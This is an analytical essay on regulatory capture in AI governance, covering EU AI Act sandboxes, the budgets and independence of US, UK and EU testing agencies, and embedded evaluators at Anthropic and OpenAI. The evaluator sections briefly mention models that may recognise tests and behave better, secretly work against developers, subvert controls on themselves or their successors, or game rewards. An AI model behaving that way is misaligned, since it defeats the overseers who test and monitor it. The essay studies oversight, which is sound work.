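A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product with the regulator's guidance and some relief from penalties or rules. A company that doesn't know how the AI Act applies to its product may be able to use one to get help from the authority that enforces the Act. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016 for new financial technology, and more than fifty countries have since set up their own. Sandboxes make Ayres and Braithwaite's dilemma acute because they depend on close contact between regulator and firm, which makes both cooperation and capture easier.

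### How an AI Act sandbox works

Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. States can share a sandbox or join an existing one that covers them as well as their own would.

The later date leaves companies little time, since most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. Authorities have three months to answer an application, so if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applies at once may not hear back until a month before the duties begin.

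Taking part in a sandbox is voluntary. Entry criteria must be transparent and fair, and small firms normally pay nothing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, would have authorities consider how much regulators could learn from a project, whether it serves the public interest and whether it is economically viable. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), objected that authorities may find it impossible to judge viability, which is not a criterion in the Act.

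Suppose a company has built software to screen job applicants and doesn't know how to show that it treats disabled people fairly. The company and the national authority first agree on a sandbox plan covering the objectives, methods, timetable and safeguards. The company then tests the software under supervision, possibly on real applicants, while the authority explains what the Act requires. If the tests reveal a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. If it can't, the authority may suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office if it does.

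Article 59, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, allows certain public-interest projects in a sandbox to use personal data collected for another purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) summarises the conditions. The project must need the data, and the developer must keep it secure, share it with no outside parties and delete it afterwards. The developer must also publish a summary of the project, unless it involves sensitive law enforcement data. Other projects, probably including the recruitment software, need a legal basis in ordinary data protection law.

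Authorities cannot fine a company in a sandbox for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the regulators responsible for them helped supervise the product and gave guidance on compliance. A data protection authority that takes part may therefore lose its power to fine the company. Article 57 sets no end date for the protection. This could cause disputes because the Act's main duties apply once a product is on the market.

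The company remains liable for any damage its tests do to others, so a wrongly rejected applicant could still sue where the law gives them a claim. Authorities also keep their power to order corrections.

At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. Since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, the report may matter most when an authority investigates a product already on sale. Under the Commission's draft, leaving a sandbox is not an approval and gives no presumption of conformity, though customers may mistake it for approval.

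The public can read an exit report only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the AI Board, in which member states are represented, need the company's agreement to see it. National authorities must still publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. The EDPS noted that two provisions in the draft deal with publishing exit reports or their key findings, and asked whether the second applies when a company has refused. If it does, authorities could publish the main findings anyway, which would greatly weaken the company's veto.

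### Spain's early start

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had an operating AI sandbox. Five other member states were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. The Future of Life Institute had also described Denmark's sandbox as operational, but that scheme focused on data protection law.

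Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines that December, which also benefited companies outside the sandbox. Guidelines do not show how well the 12 products worked or how strictly AESIA treated them.

Even a perfect record from 12 products would be weak evidence. If each product had a 10% chance of later breaking the Act, there would still be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none did.

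### The adviser later becomes the judge

Suppose the authority tells the recruitment company that a particular fairness test is good enough. A year after the software goes on sale, rejected applicants show that the test missed a serious bias. To act against the company, the authority would have to admit that its advice was poor. The officials may also have worked with the company's engineers for months and come to trust them. They could be lenient without realising it.

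Confidentiality makes this harder to detect. It also makes the authority's silence more valuable to the company, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. Other people could learn what happened from the exit report, but the company can stop them from reading it.

Article 57 lists five objectives for sandboxes, including innovation, competitiveness and faster access to the market. Preventing harm is not on the list, although the article requires authorities to help identify risks. They must also use their discretion to support innovation. The easiest way for an authority to look successful is to count the companies it has helped. In its 2017 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the FCA noted that about 90% of the firms that had completed testing in its first group were moving towards a wider launch. A high figure could mean that the sandbox improved the products or that the FCA demanded too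 little of them.

Authorities may also compete for applicants. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as the three main challenges for member states. Marcelin warns that companies might choose less stringent sandboxes. This would have effects well beyond one country, because participation in any national sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. Common rules should limit differences between sandboxes, but Article 58 also gives authorities as much flexibility as possible.

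On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for all kinds of regulatory sandboxes. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they include procedures for stopping harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating the results. Better evaluation could expose a lenient authority. But the principles are a recommendation, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the original proposal as non-binding.

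The conflict between advising and judging would be sharpest at the EU level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office open a sandbox for products a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is also, with some exceptions, the only body that can enforce the Act against their providers. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority in the sandbox, so frontier developers may not be its main users.

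Outsiders have only a small role. Article 58 lists groups that sandboxes should help to involve, including notified bodies, standards organisations, companies and individual researchers, but not consumer groups or trade unions. The preamble to the Commission's draft says that civil society organisations should be involved "where appropriate". Under tripartism, these organisations would have the right to see the authority's files and to take part in negotiating the sandbox plan.

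### What a regulator can learn from inside

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that people pay too much attention to which rules a sandbox relaxes and overlook how it produces knowledge for regulators. Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" as one of its five objectives. Authorities must recommend changes to the Act in their annual reports where relevant.

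The sandbox plan could stop companies from reporting only their favourable results, which is what the bank does in Hakenes and Schnabel's urn model. For example, if biased recruitment software has a 10% chance of passing any one fairness test by luck, a company that runs 20 independent tests in private has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one pass, and can report only that one. If the plan names a single test in advance and the authority sees the result, the software's chance of passing is 10%.

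Authorities would also see failed attempts, last-minute fixes and disagreements among engineers, which companies tend to leave out of formal documents. Under the Commission's draft, authorities would keep their own records and could ask participants for more information. An official who had supervised several recruitment tools would be harder to mislead about the next one.

However, authorities can learn only from companies that apply. A company that suspects its product is dangerous has good reason to stay away, so officials may think the market is safer than it is. Officials also need time and expertise to learn from the companies that do take part. Marcelin reports a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

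### Financial sandboxes help firms raise money

Firms that successfully completed testing in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and authorisation took 40% less time than usual, according to figures quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The first figure is a poor measure of the sandbox's effect, because stronger firms may be more likely to get in and to finish. Suppose ten firms out of a hundred would raise £10 million each without any help and the rest £1 million each. A sandbox that admitted only those ten and did nothing for them would appear to have increased their investment tenfold. The European draft's viability criterion would make the effect of AI sandboxes hard to measure for the same reason.

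*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful comparison. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the paper could compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered the sandbox with the change over the same period at firms outside it. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. There were signs that the sandbox worked by giving investors better information and by reducing the cost of regulation.

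The two estimates concern somewhat different groups of firms, but the gap between 15% and 560% suggests that selection explains much of the larger figure. Selection could also explain some of the smaller one, because firms were not admitted at random and might have applied just when their business was about to take off.

Fundraising does not measure capture. Investors might pay more for a firm because the sandbox has made its product safer, or because they expect the regulator to treat it leniently. Faster authorisation is just as ambiguous, since the FCA may have asked its questions earlier or asked fewer.

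*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Brown and Piroska, 2022) criticizes sandboxes for "riskwashing", meaning that they can make financial products look less risky than they are. A firm can tell customers that it worked with the regulator, and the regulator has a stake in the firm's success. This argument is about the politics of sandboxes, and Brown and Piroska did not test whether products from sandboxes were riskier.

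The American law professor Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), worries that regulators will give up consumer protection to promote innovation, especially if jurisdictions compete for the same firms. This concern applies most directly to sandboxes that suspend rules. The FCA had already responded to such concerns by agreeing customised safeguards with each firm for its tests. These probably protected customers during the trial but not after a full launch.

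Cornelli and colleagues studied funding, survival and patents, and the FCA's headline figures cover speed, investment and launches. None of these outcomes shows whether customers of sandbox firms lost more money, complained more or got less help from the regulator when things went wrong.

### How to test for leniency

If a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the authority could choose among them by lottery. A few years later, independent testers who did not know which companies had taken part could check all those applicants' products, and researchers could compare the testers' findings with what the authority had done.

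The testers might examine 100 products from the sandbox and 100 from companies that lost the lottery. If they found serious faults in 20 of each, but the authority had acted against 5 sandbox products and 15 of the others, the authority was probably being lenient towards companies it had advised. If they found serious faults in 5 sandbox products and 20 of the others, and the authority had acted against nearly all the faulty products, the sandbox had made products safer. In both cases the authority acted against fewer sandbox products, so an analyst who had only the enforcement figures might mistake the second case for capture.

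For years, most AI sandboxes will be too small for such a study. Authorities could still publish how often they rejected applicants, suspended tests and changed their guidance after a company objected. A separate team could handle any later investigation, so that officials would not judge their own advice. To show capture rather than an official's reluctance to admit a mistake, researchers would also need evidence that the company had influenced the decision.

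### American sandboxes can suspend rules

An AI Act sandbox offers protection from fines, but the American schemes can go further and suspend the rules themselves.

| Scheme | Who grants relief | What a company can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or the AI Office | Guidance and protection from fines | National sandboxes due by August 2027 |
| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | An agreement that softens or waives specified state rules | Law passed in 2024; agreements signed |
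| Texas | Department of Information Resources | Waivers of some state rules for up to 36 months | Law in force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | White House science office, with federal agencies | Two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total | Bill introduced in September 2025 |

Utah provides some evidence that a sandbox can lead to stricter rules. The state's AI office made its first agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers, and studied AI in mental health more widely. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their suppliers can do with users' data. An office serving only the industry would have had little reason to help produce such a law, though companies with good privacy practices may have welcomed it.

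In Texas, the attorney general cannot pursue a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived for the test, but the state cannot waive the AI law's core prohibitions, such as the ban on developing AI to encourage people to harm themselves. Participants must report to the department every quarter, which should give the state at least some information in return for the waivers.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, would let companies ask for relief from federal rules that they think hold back AI. The White House science office could overrule an agency that refused. This would reduce the risk that an agency blocks useful products out of excessive caution, but a company would need to win over only one political office to escape rules that many specialist agencies enforce. A company could also hold waivers for ten years, which is too long for a test. The bill will lapse when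 the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

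## How large and how independent the AI agencies are

Officials can learn from a developer's test only if they understand it well enough to notice what is missing. An agency needs skilled people, money and computers to do this. The main agencies for frontier AI have very different amounts of each, and the agency with the strongest legal powers does not have the most testers.

### Staff, money and pay

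Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest testing team. It had grown to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026 and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, its parent department. The institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year, plus priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

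CAISI is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the year's working budget at about $15 million by counting part of a federal loan. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

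IFP wants a bigger centre and estimates that the tasks in the Trump administration's AI plan would cost $84 million a year, including about $6 million for computing. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, while a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require.

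The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission's website. That figure includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so it is not comparable with the British one.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Budget for roughly 28 technical staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 of all kinds (2025) |
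| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Normal pay ceiling | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000) | EU civil service scales |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes, and it can seek fines for refusal |

The American and British pay ceilings are almost identical, although both have exceptions for senior people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Paying five engineers $2 million each would use up CAISI's entire appropriation.

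The British government is setting up a laboratory to apply AI to biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about three times the AI Security Institute's yearly funding.

The ratio exaggerates the gap in some ways. Supplying a pound of credit probably costs a developer less than a pound, and the laboratory may take several years to spend it. The institute also has its public computers, and finding a flaw costs much less than building the model. The New York Times reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute needs money to look for many kinds of flaw in many models, and to look again each time a developer changes a model.

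IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This comparison is more dramatic but less useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so there is no reason for the two shares to match.

### How agencies get models to test

CAISI and the British institute both get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and have since been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking capabilities. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic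 announced the model.

If the institute offended a developer, it would lose access to the company's products before release, when a warning is most useful, though it could still test them once they were on sale. It could also lose some of its insight into how the company works, though accounts differ on how much it has. The institute describes "privileged access" to developers' approaches, while the New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. As with the redactions in developers' reports, outsiders can't tell how much of this secrecy is for safety and how much is to protect its relationship with developers.

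The most serious known threat to British access came in September 2026, when the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take it for granted. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls the reversal a big win for Britain. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that, if necessary, the government would look at a law compelling the companies to cooperate with the institute. Even with such a law, a developer might face contradictory instructions from the British and American governments.

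The AI Office has less to lose by publishing unfavorable findings than an agency that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, because it can legally demand access to their models. But an angry developer could still answer every request slowly and through lawyers, or delay its European launch. Losing a developer's informal help would hurt an office with few testers more than one with many.

Agencies can also test models that anyone can download. According to NIST, CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A developer cannot withdraw such a model, so the agency can publish any findings without losing access. But attackers get the model at the same time as the agency does.

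This difference may help to explain what CAISSI publishes. It has reportedly stopped releasing its findings on frontier models, but NIST still posts the centre's draft guidance and its news about Z.ai's models, including one released in August 2026. A tester could behave this way because it feared losing access, or because the government had told it to keep American secrets and track Chinese competitors. The public record suggests something closer to the second explanation.

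### The White House and CAISSI

In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters reported this in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. The same month, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also run the centre since then.

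In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) argued that publication would help America keep its competitive edge.

In October, according to Reuters, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, wrote that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House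 did not answer the AP's specific questions.

The evidence for closer White House control is fairly good, since several news organisations and a senator from the president's party describe parts of it. The evidence about motives is much weaker. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could distort the centre's findings, or that officials might mute them to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

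### Political control is not industry capture

Political control means that elected leaders or their appointees decide what an agency does. Some of it is desirable, since voters can remove a president but not an agency's testing team. It becomes industry capture only if companies get politicians to use that control in the companies' favor, at the public's expense.

Several of the administration's decisions in 2026 went against what developers wanted. A Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and officials asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The White House later began deciding which organisations could use some frontier models, though it called the arrangement voluntary,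 according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that it probably did not want a weak tester, although it may have preferred one federal tester to many state regulators.

Still, political control can make capture easier. Suppose a developer wants to suppress a finding, and there is a 20% chance that the agency's director will agree. If a White House official can also block publication, and would independently agree with the same probability, the chance that at least one of them agrees is 36% (1 − 0.8²). The official may also be easier to approach than a NIST scientist, because political appointees meet company executives about many other things. Laffont and Tirole's list of favours included campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, which helps a company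 capture the agency only if politicians have that influence.

If the centre publishes nothing about American models, no outsider will notice that a particular report is missing. An acting director with another full-time job may also find it harder to resist pressure, and an informal reporting line may leave few documents for Congress to request.

The centre also has a conflict that does not depend on pressure from companies. Its focus areas, as NIST (2026) presented them in March, include supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and of American AI abroad. An official could soften a finding out of sincere concern for those goals. This would benefit developers, but it would meet the definition of capture only if they had lobbied for the goals or the decision.

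### Moves between agencies and developers

People have moved between AI companies and government in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers what checks they had made. ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, but Clifford could learn commercially valuable information there.

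Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth £10,000 in early 2023 would have grown to £2.25 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Selling the stake removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the prospect of a future job can still influence officials who own no shares.

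None of these moves shows that anyone treated a developer leniently. To find out whether job prospects affect decisions, researchers need to study an agency that makes thousands of similar decisions.

For *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann identified examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office who later joined firms whose clients' patent applications they had reviewed. They then checked whether those examiners had been unusually generous to their future employers. Suppose an examiner grants 75% of the applications filed by a future employer and 65% of the rest, while colleagues grant 66% and 65% respectively. The future employer's applications may be slightly better than average, but that explains only one point of the examiner's ten-point gap.

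Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more generous to other firms they might have hoped to join, especially in years when those firms were hiring. That second pattern makes it less likely that the firms simply recruited examiners who already liked their work. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the results suggestive of capture, and their study is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a job can change an official's decisions.

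*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same American banks, which they examine in turn on a schedule fixed by rule. Because the bank is the same and does not choose whose turn it is, a consistent difference in ratings must come mostly from the supervisors. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks in states with relatively lenient supervisors also failed more often.

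Agarwal and his co-authors tested whether state bank supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, and found no support for this. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy than federal supervisors did, and differences in resources explained some of the gap in leniency between them. CAISI resembles the state supervisors because it has a duty to promote American AI and a small budget. Banning its staff from taking jobs with developers would not solve either problem.

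AI testing differs from both cases. An examiner can grant a patent alone, but a CAISI tester can only report a result, and a British team may have tested the same model. But an examiner can look for work at hundreds of firms, while an AI tester who wants to keep working on frontier models has only a few possible employers, and each will know who wrote an embarrassing report.

### The case for hiring from industry

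Kratsios told the House hearing that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre should therefore recruit talented people for "tours of duty". In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving encouraged other technical people to follow him into government. An agency that refused to hire anyone from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would exclude many of the people who know how AI models fail.

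The British institute's record gives some support to this view. Its staff include alumni of several leading labs, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading AI model they have tested. Industry experience has evidently not stopped them from finding faults, although we cannot tell from the record whether they left any out. The view also fits Hakenes and Schnabel's model, in which officials accept bad arguments because they cannot refute them and want to hide this. Someone who has built similar systems is better able to refute a developer's bad argument.

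The hope of a job in industry can make officials tougher, because firms may want to hire people who have shown skill at finding problems. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found that those who later joined private law firms had, on average, enforced the rules more aggressively. They also found signs of leniency among some of the lawyers. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC have reason to hire former SEC lawyers who enforced the rules aggressively, because clients will pay for that skill. An AI developer may likewise want to hire a tester who broke its safeguards, provided that the tester reported the flaw privately and gave the company time to fix it, but it has less reason to hire one who published a finding that delayed a launch.

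## Outside evaluators of AI companies: who chooses, pays and edits them

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting staff from other organisations work inside their offices, where they can see things that most government testers cannot. These embedded evaluators could catch many of the things companies leave out when they report on themselves. But each company chose its own evaluators, can redact parts of what they write, and can stop inviting them. The arrangements show what terms a company will accept, but they are a few months old and involve only two developers, which is too little evidence to judge how such terms usually work out.

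### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains why this is not enough. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and nobody can check these by testing the model alone. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

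Apollo's main example is an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose well before OpenAI had one.

Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because an outsider can't inspect a company's monitoring through a chatbot. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An embedded evaluator's work is particularly hard to repeat, since few other people have the same access.

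### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access, with company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

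On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the commitment, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

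| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What evaluators can see | Who may redact or delay | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Anthropic, by withdrawing access; METR, by leaving |
| Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors for its part; the others' terms may differ | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI, by not extending the pilots; the assessors, by leaving |

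Outside evaluations at OpenAI differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months following models through training, testing and internal use. They will look for attempts by a model to subvert the controls on itself or its successors. Transluce has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

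A company can influence a report by choosing its scope, even if it doesn't edit the text. Suppose a developer is confident about its alignment tests but suspects that its monitoring is poor. It can invite evaluators to review only the tests. They publish an accurate, favourable report, and some readers take it as a verdict on the whole company.

Apollo negotiated some protection against this. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including when it can't examine something important. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it examined.

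### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test of embedded evaluation so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time workers inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. That is a little over half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

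METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also reported a result that complicated this estimate: the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

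The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

One can see this as a success. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, and readers know that much of the supporting evidence is not public. METR did not have to pretend that its conclusions rested on the public evidence.

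One can also see it as a failure, because the company under examination decided how much of the case against it the public would see. Suppose an evaluator has seven pieces of evidence that suggest fast acceleration and three that suggest slow acceleration, and the company redacts six of the seven. Someone who counted only the published evidence would conclude that acceleration was slow. Under METR's terms, the evaluator could still report that it was fast. Readers would notice that this conclusion did not match the published evidence, but they would have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

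METR does not suggest that Anthropic picked its redactions this way. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would therefore be especially useful, but the redactions make one very hard to get.

The more favourable view is right about what matters most in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the firm gains by keeping the agency's conclusion from Congress. Anthropic did not get to hide the evaluator's conclusion. But the agency in the model cannot forge evidence, whereas readers of a heavily redacted report can't rule out that the evaluator made a mistake or was too lenient. The public now relies somewhat less on Anthropic and more on METR. This is an improvement because METR is clearly more independent than Anthropic, but how much of one depends on METR's own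 ties to the industry.

Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about how quickly a company improves its models, which rivals would like to know. If the subject explains the difference, outsiders will find it hardest to check evaluators' work on the pace of AI research, where governments need good evidence.

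### A parliamentary request for the missing evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers progress faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

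Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

This explanation is possible, but Anthropic has also called for the whole industry to slow down, and a company that sincerely wanted that would not want to help its rivals speed up. Its commercial interest and its stated safety concern are both reasons to redact the public version, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

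Byrne's second request, for a confidential copy of the report, is a better test of Anthropic's stated concern about accelerating other developers. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so the copy would help rivals only if it leaked. If Anthropic refused, or declined to propose a safer way for the committee to read the report, that concern would be a less convincing explanation.

### Money

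METR has gone further than most auditors to avoid depending on the companies it examines. It says it is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It gets some money from governments, including a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract to provide technical help to the EU AI Office.

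METR accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which AI developers measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is therefore not financially independent, since tokens are the main thing these companies sell.

An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so access for that purpose is not a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. If a developer gave an evaluator tokens worth $5 million a year and then stopped, the evaluator would have to raise another $5 million or do less research. METR has received tokens from several competing developers, which should make it easier to risk displeasing one of them. The amount it gets from each developer matters more than whether the support comes in cash.

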